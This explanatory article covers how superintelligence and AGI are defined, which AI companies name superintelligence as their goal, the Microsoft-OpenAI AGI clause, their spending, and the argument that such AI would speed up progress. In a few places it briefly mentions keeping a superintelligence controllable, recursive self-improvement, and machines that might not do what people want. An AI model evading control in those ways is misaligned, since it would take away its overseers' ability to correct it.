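# Superintelligence as the declared goal of AI companies, and the claim that it will transform science, business, war and government

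## What superintelligence means

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of intelligence far above that of the most gifted people in nearly every kind of mental work. Most writers today use the word to mean artificial superintelligence (ASI), a computer system with that level of intelligence. For decades, the idea was discussed mainly by philosophers and a few computer scientists. Several of the largest AI companies now say that they are building superintelligence and that it will change how science, business, war and government work. They do not all mean the same thing by the word, and the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "powerful AI" also lack settled definitions. Since September 2026, the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI of every kind.

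### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

An early definition that people still quote comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for any case in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

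Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a fair guess at today's neural networks, and wrote that humanity's survival depended on building it early. His argument also required the machine to be "docile enough" to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Gizmodo quotes this condition, but people often leave it out when they retell the argument.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reworked the idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human mental performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Good had written simply "all", but some qualification like "virtually" is unavoidable. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Superintelligent* (2016) that no mind can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe, because correct play ends in a draw.

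Bostrom also wrote "intellect" rather than "machine", so his definition can include things other than a single computer. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the book, summarises the three forms Bostrom distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what people do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is strongest on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

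### Artificial general intelligence

Companies usually treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, as a milestone before superintelligence. More precise definitions differ. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces an early one to a 1997 discussion of international security, where AGI meant systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

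In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions, including OpenAI's. They liked economic value as a criterion because it can be measured, but objected that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that law or custom can stop a capable system from earning anything. Their own proposal, made at Google DeepMind, is a grid that rates systems by how well they perform compared with people and by whether they do so on one narrow task or a wide range of tasks.

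| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly (spelling and grammar), DALL-E 2 (images) | None |
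| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold (proteins), Stockfish (chess) | None; such a system would be ASI |

The percentiles refer to people who already have the skill. For example, a system's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To receive a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition at about the Exceptional level and several older academic definitions at the Competent level. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may be thinking of different systems, one at the 50th percentile and one at the 99th.

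### DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in June 2026, with a higher standard for the top of the scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with the Competent level in the older grid. The match is not exact, because Morris and colleagues compare a system with skilled adults, whereas the newer paper uses the median performance of today's humans. The two standards differ widely on specialised work, since the median human cannot write software or read an X-ray.

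Genewein and colleagues define ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They compare it with groups because companies already run very large numbers of copies of today's models at once, and it is hard to say where one artificial mind stops and a team of them begins. That distinction matters less if the system has to outperform large human organisations.

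Their illustration is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, with the technology available in 2010. A group of 20,000, about as many people as work in a specialised research field or a large corporation, would put in 200,000 person-years. A superintelligence would reliably have to do better than the group in about a tenth of the time, or within a year. The best individual expert, whom a system must beat to reach the top level of the older grid, contributes one person-year in that time.

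If an AI system worked at the level and pace of one expert, 200,000 copies would do 200,000 person-years of work in a year, as would 20,000 copies running ten times as fast. This comparison covers only hours worked, and it holds only if the work can be divided among the copies without loss. Many hard problems can't be divided that way.

The 2010 date limits the tools a human team can use. Without a limit, the team could always win by building a superintelligence first and handing it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining a system as superintelligent if a large group of people working with it do no better than it does alone. They judged this a higher bar than the one they chose, potentially much higher, and set it aside.

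Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that is smarter than leading experts in most fields and can run as many fast copies, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A single copy would probably fall between AGI and ASI on DeepMind's scale, where Genewein and colleagues place a system that performs at expert level, but not above, across a broad set of tasks. A datacenter full of such copies could count as ASI, depending on how well they work together.

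Other terms define AI systems by their effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It warns against confusing three events: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; products and workflows come to include it; and productivity, labour markets or national security measurably change. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The definitions from Bostrom and DeepMind cover only the first event.

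### Narrow, general and jagged ability

DeepMind built two systems that far outperform people but meet none of the definitions above. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than human champions. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at that task. Genewein and colleagues do not count either system as ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain. AlphaFold cannot help with a contract dispute, or even with choosing which protein a laboratory should study next.

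A slight change in the task shows most clearly how much the missing breadth matters. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gave the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess. They wrote that if the rules of chess were changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable opponent, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, are not narrow in this way, but they are uneven, performing far above people on some tasks and below them on others. Researchers call this pattern jagged capability. Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI system generated in a single batch, many with computer-checked proofs. They also report that today's models have clear practical limits in learning continually, handling very long tasks and planning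 robustly. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measured an earlier stage of this pattern by adapting tests of human cognition to AI. Sarma and colleagues report that on these tests, where 100 percent is the level of a well-educated adult, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with severe weakness in long-term memory.

If abilities develop this unevenly, a system will qualify as AGI only once its weakest abilities are good enough, and by then its strongest will have passed human level long before. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Sarma and colleagues say abilities may never even out, in which case there might be no clear moment when a system becomes generally intelligent.

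### A formula for intelligence

All of these definitions use people as the standard. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also wrote *From AGI to ASI* with twelve co-authors, proposed one that does not. They started from the informal statement that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of it mathematically.

In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Almost any game, test or job can take this form. The score that Legg and Hutter give an agent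 is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent: a program, an animal or a person, anything that chooses its next action from what has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
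- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment carries. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit description.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, and Σ means "add up".

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests for people rely on it too. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

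Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure. It earns very high reward in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward elsewhere. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best of them, scores higher because it picks up simple regularities in a great many environments. The highest score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen and picks the action with the best expected long-run reward. The scale is continuous, and Genewein and colleagues use this to justify loose boundaries. They treat AGI and ASI as regions on the scale and hold that what matters is the large distance between them.

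The score itself cannot serve as a test because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test difficult to build. The ranking of two agents can also change with the choice of reference computer, a problem for which Legg and Hutter had no elegant solution. Nor did they know where people belong on the scale, which makes it hard to locate superintelligence on it. They thought a person might not score very far above some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

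*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula's weighting. Genewein and colleagues grant that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. They say they do not apply the score literally. The score defines "more generally intelligent" precisely, but no company could use it to show that its product had become superintelligent.

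### What computing power adds, and what it cannot remove

Why expect machines to pass the human level at all, rather than stop near it? Much of the answer lies in what software can do and a brain cannot. Genewein and colleagues list advantages that grow with effective compute, which is computing power counted together with gains in hardware, spending and the efficiency of algorithms:

- Speed. A model can take in several books in seconds. With more computing power it can also reason faster, or follow many lines of reasoning at once.
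- Memory. Working memory can be far larger than a person's, and existing systems already memorise large parts of the internet.
- Copying. Engineers can duplicate a system exactly, with everything it has learned, then pause it, restore it from a backup or move it to a better computer.
- Shared experience. Copies can exchange records of what they have done, and identical copies can even pool the raw signals from which they learn. People have to pass on what they know through speech, writing and years of teaching.

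These advantages lead fairly directly to two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, speed and collective. It is less clear whether more computing power also produces the third form, quality, and Genewein and colleagues count this among the large open questions about how AI might get from AGI to ASI. They also mention drawbacks of digital minds. Analog hardware, such as a brain, could in principle use less energy. Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep models of the world because they can take in and give out so little information at a time, and that machines without this limit may never need to form such models.

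A superintelligence would still not be all-knowing or all-powerful. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and computation uses energy. Some mathematical problems cannot be solved by any procedure, and others would take impractically long to solve exactly, though approximate answers are often good enough. Measurements are imprecise, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict. Genewein and colleagues also note that an experiment on a living body, the weather or an economy has to run at its own pace unless someone can simulate it accurately enough, and that building things takes time, energy and materials.

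Those last two probably matter more than the theorems of logic for the promises that companies make about medicine and industry. But such general limits are of very little help in particular cases. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to work out from them whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

### What "in every domain" leaves open

Critics charge that companies are pursuing an ill-defined goal, and even the most careful definitions leave gaps. One gap concerns whom the machine must outdo. Good's definition refers to the cleverest individual, while DeepMind's refers to an organisation. Companies seldom say which they mean, although by the calculation above the choice could change the amount of work a system must match within a year by a factor of 200,000.

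Morris and colleagues write that nobody could list every task a general intelligence might do. They don't fix the share it must master, though they guess that the figure will be very high and probably short of 100 percent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead breaks human cognition into the abilities that an AGI should match. This is more orderly than an open-ended list of tasks, but it doesn't cover the abilities beyond human cognition that a quality superintelligence would add.

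The comparison also depends on which tools people have. A radiologist with image-analysis software, or a programmer with an AI agent, is much harder to outperform than the same person alone. DeepMind's 2010 rule fixes the basis for comparison, but it means comparing a future machine with a workforce that no longer exists. Morris and colleagues suggest deciding case by case. For example, a self-driving car's safety should be judged against that of a driver with modern safety aids, since that is who the car would replace.

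The largest gap in these definitions is physical work. Morris and colleagues don't require it for AGI, though they say that skill with objects makes a system more general. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, by contrast, included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen among five proposed tests. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" would, on a plain reading, cover plumbing and surgery, but Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant this, since it had closed its robotics research division in 2021. Genewein and colleagues refer to virtually all human activity but leave predictions about robotics out of their study. A system could meet several of these definitions and still need people, or robots built by someone else, to wire a house or carry out laboratory experiments.

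## How superintelligence became a company goal, and who pursues it

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft began calling their goal superintelligence between 2023 and 2025. For most of the 2010s, companies trying to build human-level AI did not use that word for their goal. Google DeepMind and several others still prefer AGI, and OpenAI uses both terms, depending on the document.

### Human-level AI and AGI, 2010 to 2019

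Shane Legg, co-author of the formula for intelligence, helped found DeepMind in 2010, four years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The company aimed to build general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, writing for DeepMind (2019), recalled founding it with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. DeepMind's name first appeared in public at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Hassabis had spent a year seeking an invitation, according to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*. He lectured on what AI researchers could learn from the brain, but his real aim was to get a minute with Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

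Thiel also backed OpenAI, alongside Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Reid Hoffman, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). OpenAI's founding announcement (2015) described a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges, of which its founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the following few years. In the announcement, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote of "human-level AI", which in the extreme case would match people at virtually every intellectual task, and did not use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". But when an interviewer asked Altman whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, he said he thought it would, and that everyone would be able to use it because it would be open source.

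OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses the term AGI twelve times but never mentions superintelligence. In it, OpenAI promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In *The OpenAI Mission* (2019), Brockman and Sutskever announced a new legal structure, OpenAI LP, created chiefly to raise more capital. Microsoft invested in OpenAI that July.

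### Superintelligence as a goal, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's leaders adopted the word "superintelligence" six months after they released ChatGPT. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever used it to mean "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Genewein and colleagues set a similar standard three years later.

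At this stage the word mostly referred to a danger. The three proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. They wanted companies to remain free to develop weaker systems without licences or audits, and they thought ordinary regulation was enough for existing products. The word therefore also distinguished the systems OpenAI wanted governments to control from the products it was selling. The three still intended to build superintelligence, partly for its benefits and partly because they thought stopping everyone else would be risky and difficult.

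Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after voting to remove Altman as chief executive. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. SSI calls itself the "world's first straight-shot SSI lab" and intends to build a safe superintelligence directly, without the distraction of product cycles. By March 2025 investors valued it at $30 billion, although it had about 20 employees and no revenue. Much of that price probably reflected Sutskever's reputation, but investors also accepted superintelligence as a company's entire business plan. Meta tried to buy SSI that year, but Sutskever refused, and Gross left for Meta in July.

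Two much larger companies made superintelligence their main stated goal in June 2025. Altman wrote of OpenAI in *The Gentle Singularity*, "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". He suggested that the industry first solve alignment, which means getting AI systems to act reliably on what people want in the long run, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

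On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* (Goldman, 2025) quotes an internal memo in which he wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and promised "personal superintelligence for everyone". Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI, came to lead the organisation as part of a $14.3 billion deal with Scale. The memo also named eleven researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much of the organisation consisted of Meta's existing research and product teams, joined by one new lab. A month later, in a public letter that VentureBeat reprinted, Zuckerberg wrote more confidently that superintelligence was "now in sight", and cited "glimpses" of Meta's AI systems improving themselves.

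### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft adopted the word "superintelligence" later, partly because its contract with OpenAI had kept it from competing to build such systems. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the contract's AGI clause through the companies' public statements. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under the clause, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI.

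This made the definition of AGI worth a great deal of money, and OpenAI alone could decide when a system met it. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft feared OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely because of a high-performing model. The Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" is too vague to settle such a dispute. Willison quotes a December 2024 press report that describes a firmer test in the companies' 2023 agreement. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is easier to check than intelligence, but it is an odd test of AGI because a very good product with a billion paying customers might pass it.

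The contract also barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Suleyman, who had joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI unit, called this "a big limitation" for a company of its size. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes the ban slightly more narrowly, as a ban on pursuing AGI without OpenAI.

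The companies have since revised the terms twice. OpenAI announced the revisions on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and 27 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI alone | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | The announcement does not mention AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | End at AGI | Last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI; exclusive only until AGI | Last through 2032, without exclusivity |
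| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Barred | Allowed, with a computing limit if it uses OpenAI's technology before AGI is declared | No new restriction announced |
| Share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Terms not public | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | Continues through 2030, up to a fixed total |

The October revision set a separate term for Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the restructured company, a stake worth about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

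In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the AGI definition and process were "unchanged". Two months later the AGI clause was apparently gone, which would mean the two companies no longer need to agree on whether AGI has arrived. Willison infers this from the April announcement, under which OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and The Decoder also reports that the clause has ended. The inference is strong because both the payments and the licence now have fixed end dates, but the full contract is not public.

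Nine days after the October revision, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes AGI as the point where AI can match people at all tasks, and superintelligence as performance far beyond that. He proposes to build something narrower, a "humanist superintelligence" made up of systems that "tend towards the domain specific", such as a medical superintelligence for diagnosis and treatment. Under Bostrom's definition or DeepMind's, such a system would not be a superintelligence, and neither is AlphaFold. Suleyman presents the narrowness as a safety measure, arguing that focused systems are easier to contain and align.

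### How OpenAI's mission statement changed

An American non-profit has to describe its mission in its yearly tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether it still deserves its exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared OpenAI's returns from 2016 to 2024:

- **2016:** OpenAI aims to "advance digital intelligence" for the benefit of "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wants to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly.
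- **2018:** The sentence about sharing plans and working within a larger community disappears.
- **2020:** "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity".
- **2021:** "General-purpose artificial intelligence" replaces "digital intelligence". OpenAI now intends to develop and deploy safe AI itself, where before it would help the world to build it.
- **2022:** The word "safely" enters, so that OpenAI's mission is to build AI that "safely benefits humanity".
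- **2024:** One sentence remains, in which the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The references to safety and to financial return are both gone.

The sentence that survived the 2024 cut is nearly word for word the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which has a section on long-term safety, so the cut is less drastic than it looks. The removal of the phrase about financial return is probably more informative. By then OpenAI had been raising money from investors for five years, and the phrase no longer described how it worked.

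The word "safely" has also disappeared from a sentence in OpenAI's founding announcement. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published the same day as the announcement, quotes the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website has "as possible" instead.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, the day before the second Microsoft revision, keeps AGI in OpenAI's mission. It mentions superintelligence once, as something that "a small handful of companies" might control at everyone else's expense. Ten months earlier, Altman had called OpenAI above all a superintelligence research company. The principles omit the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. The nearest equivalent is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems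 before it goes further. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November Altman and Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people.

### Meta's "personal superintelligence"

On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg set out Meta's goal at length in the company's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He expects people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years" and wants every person to have an agent that works for them around the clock. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralised control worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. The essay's most definite limit is on releases, where Meta's independent directors will have the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg also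 argues that people should direct the large majority of computing power, even if companies let some AI systems improve themselves.

Zuckerberg uses "superintelligence" for both a personal assistant that Meta can offer soon and a machine that might dominate the world. He describes it only as "beyond human capacity". His examples of his own agent's work include monitoring his sleep and planning recipes for baking with his daughter, which don't require a mind that outperforms large organisations. Elsewhere in the same essay, he considers a self-improving system that could get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and so have more intelligence than everyone else combined.

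Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Wang, Meta's AI chief, has nevertheless continued to say that superintelligence is coming. In November 2026, The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reported his warning that the next year would be critical.

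### Why the word changed

Companies began to name superintelligence as a goal partly because AGI came to seem close. According to Goldman and Kahn, Altman had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and had begun to look beyond it, although the company had yet to release a model that met that goal. Once several companies claim to be close to AGI, pursuing it no longer sets any of them apart. A company that wants to hire scarce researchers or raise very large sums then has some reason to name a bigger goal.

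OpenAI's contract with Microsoft probably also influenced the choice of the word "superintelligence", for some companies more than others. The contract gave the term "AGI" legal consequences for OpenAI, but its public terms attached none to "superintelligence". It also kept Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own until October 2025, and Microsoft announced its new team almost immediately afterward. The contract cannot explain Meta's choice, since Meta was not a party to it. It was also not an obvious motive for OpenAI in 2023, when Altman and his colleagues used "superintelligence" mainly to discuss regulation.

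Goldman and Kahn suspected rebranding, and at the time judged superintelligence "better marketing than science". The variety of adjectives attached to the term supports their view. Sutskever calls his version "safe", Zuckerberg calls his "personal" and Suleyman calls his "humanist". The adjectives distinguish the competitors from one another, and "superintelligence" is loose enough for all of them to use. Still, the term can describe a real aim. Sutskever's company has no other purpose, and OpenAI's leaders were writing about systems beyond AGI two years before the term became fashionable.

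The word has become even less informative since the US government adopted it, because a company that uses it now may only be following the government's usage. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing "superintelligence" developers.

### Who pursues superintelligence now

The table separates companies that name superintelligence as a goal from those that name AGI or something else. Quotation marks show a company's own wording, and a dash means the statement includes no specific limit.

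| Company | Stated aim | Who stated it, and when | Kind of goal | Limit attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "a superintelligence research company"; a mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Altman, June 2025; Altman, April 2026 | Superintelligence in the essay, AGI in the formal mission | Asks all leading companies to agree on capability limits, with proof of safeguards before each step |
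| Meta | "personal superintelligence for everyone" | Meta, August 2026 | Superintelligence, and also a label for products | Independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases |
| Microsoft | "humanist superintelligence" | Suleyman, November 2025 | Superintelligence in name, mostly within single fields | Restricted autonomy and continued human control |
| Safe Superintelligence | "world's first straight-shot SSI lab" | Company website, 2026 | Superintelligence | Safety is part of the goal |
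| Alibaba | AGI as a starting point, with artificial superintelligence as the final goal | Eddie Wu, chief executive, September 2025 | Superintelligence | – |
| Reflection AI | Superintelligence, starting with systems that write software on their own | Launch announcement, March 2025 | Superintelligence | – |
| Ineffable Intelligence | A superintelligence that keeps learning from its own experience | David Silver, founder, early 2026 | Superintelligence | – |
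| Anthropic | "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Dario Amodei, chief executive, October 2024 | Powerful AI | A published policy on safeguards for more capable models |
| Google DeepMind | "ultimately artificial general intelligence" | Google DeepMind, undated | AGI | To build AI "safely and responsibly" |
| xAI, part of SpaceX since February 2026 | To "understand the true nature of the universe" | Founding statement, July 2023 | AGI as a means to that end | – |
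| DeepSeek | "Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity" | Company motto | AGI | – |

Whether a company calls its goal AGI or superintelligence is a poor guide to how capable a system it is trying to build. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote the most demanding definition of superintelligence in use, but the company names only AGI as its goal. Anthropic avoids both terms where it can, but Goldman and Kahn report that it has a team working on how to control a future superintelligence. Of the large companies that use the word "superintelligence", Microsoft probably applies it to the least capable systems, since much of what Suleyman describes is a set of specialised tools.

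The two Chinese companies differ as much as the American ones do. Wu told Alibaba's annual cloud conference in 2025 that AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, says its goal is AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has presented its work more as basic research than as a business.

When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he described its purpose as building a good AGI that would try to understand the universe. He has often predicted superintelligence since then, but an owner's prediction is weaker evidence of a company's goal than a charter or mission statement. The newer start-ups state the goal more directly. Former DeepMind researchers founded both Reflection AI and Ineffable Intelligence. One of them, David Silver, had led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo.

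Some of the people competing to build this technology also fear it. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises the portraits in *The AGI Chronicles*, a book by the journalist Kevin Roose. In this account, Amodei competes out of fear, believing he must build the technology before someone reckless does. He compares himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped to start the American atomic bomb project and later tried to restrain the bomb's use. Hassabis had expected scientists and world leaders to oversee AI's development in a single laboratory, and found himself in a commercial race he had not wanted. Altman wants to grow as fast as possible, for a purpose that VandeHei calls a mystery. These are one journalist's impressions, reported second-hand, so they can't settle anyone's motives.

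### The money committed

OpenAI's first backers pledged $1 billion in 2015. In October 2025 the company ordered $250 billion of Azure cloud services, and it has also said that it intends to invest $500 billion with partners in its Stargate data centres. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its valuation in June 2026 at $852 billion, 70 percent above the figure implied by Microsoft's stake eight months earlier. Altman published a long post about the company's next phase alongside the filing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). The spending is better evidence of OpenAI's ambitions than the valuation or the post, because a valuation is only what investors think a company is worth, and a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to promise a big future. In his April principles, Altman conceded that "buying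 huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird.

The older technology companies can pay for more of this out of existing profits. Meta told investors in January 2026 to expect capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion that year, and a week later Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years, and Wu said in 2025 that it would spend more.

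These totals cover more than superintelligence, because the same data centres also serve advertisements, search results and cloud customers. Even companies that expected only better chatbots would have reason to build some of them. SSI is the clearest exception, because superintelligence is its only stated purpose. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia planned to invest $5 billion in SSI and help increase its computing power about tenfold. The planned investment equals about 4 percent of what Meta expected to spend on capital projects that year.

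## The companies' case that superintelligence would speed up everything

AI companies' leaders justify spending on this scale with a claim about the rest of the world: sufficiently capable AI would make nearly every field of human activity move faster. They seldom set the claim out step by step. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. AI can come to exceed the best people in nearly every domain.
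2. Such a system can then run as very many copies, each working faster than a person.
3. A shortage of intelligence is the main thing that holds back progress in most fields.
4. Most fields would therefore speed up greatly.

Premises 1 and 2 are about computers, which the companies know well, but their case depends mostly on premise 3, which is about laboratories, factories, hospitals and courts. Skill at building AI doesn't give anyone special insight into those. If something other than intelligence holds back a field, a million brilliant machines may change little there.

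People who expect today's methods to stall dispute premise 1, as do those who think superintelligence is too ill-defined for anyone to know when a company has built it. Premise 2 meets less resistance, though nobody is sure how well many copies could divide up a hard problem, or what running them would cost. Most doubts about faster cures and better government concern premise 3, as does the view that institutions determine the speed of change. Economists who forecast modest growth usually doubt premise 4, since they can accept that AI will speed up many tasks enormously and still deny that it will do the same for the whole economy. Arguments about war also depend on premise 4, because the question is how far one side's gains exceed the other's. Opponents of building superintelligence at all often accept all four premises but reject an unlisted assumption, that the machines will do what people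 want.

### What more intelligence can speed up

The most careful defence of premise 3 is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which supposes that powerful AI already exists and asks what would happen in the following five to ten years. The system he imagines outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in every way that a remote worker can, and work alone for days or weeks on one task. It has no body, but it can direct robots, laboratory equipment and people. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

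One copy of this system would fall short of DeepMind's bar for superintelligence, so Amodei's argument doesn't depend on any single system reaching that bar. He expects such systems to help build better ones, but he thinks the extra intelligence would matter less than people imagine, because by then other things would be in short supply.

Amodei rejects the prediction that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, because hardware and experiments take time and intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He finds it equally implausible that data or society already limits progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress.

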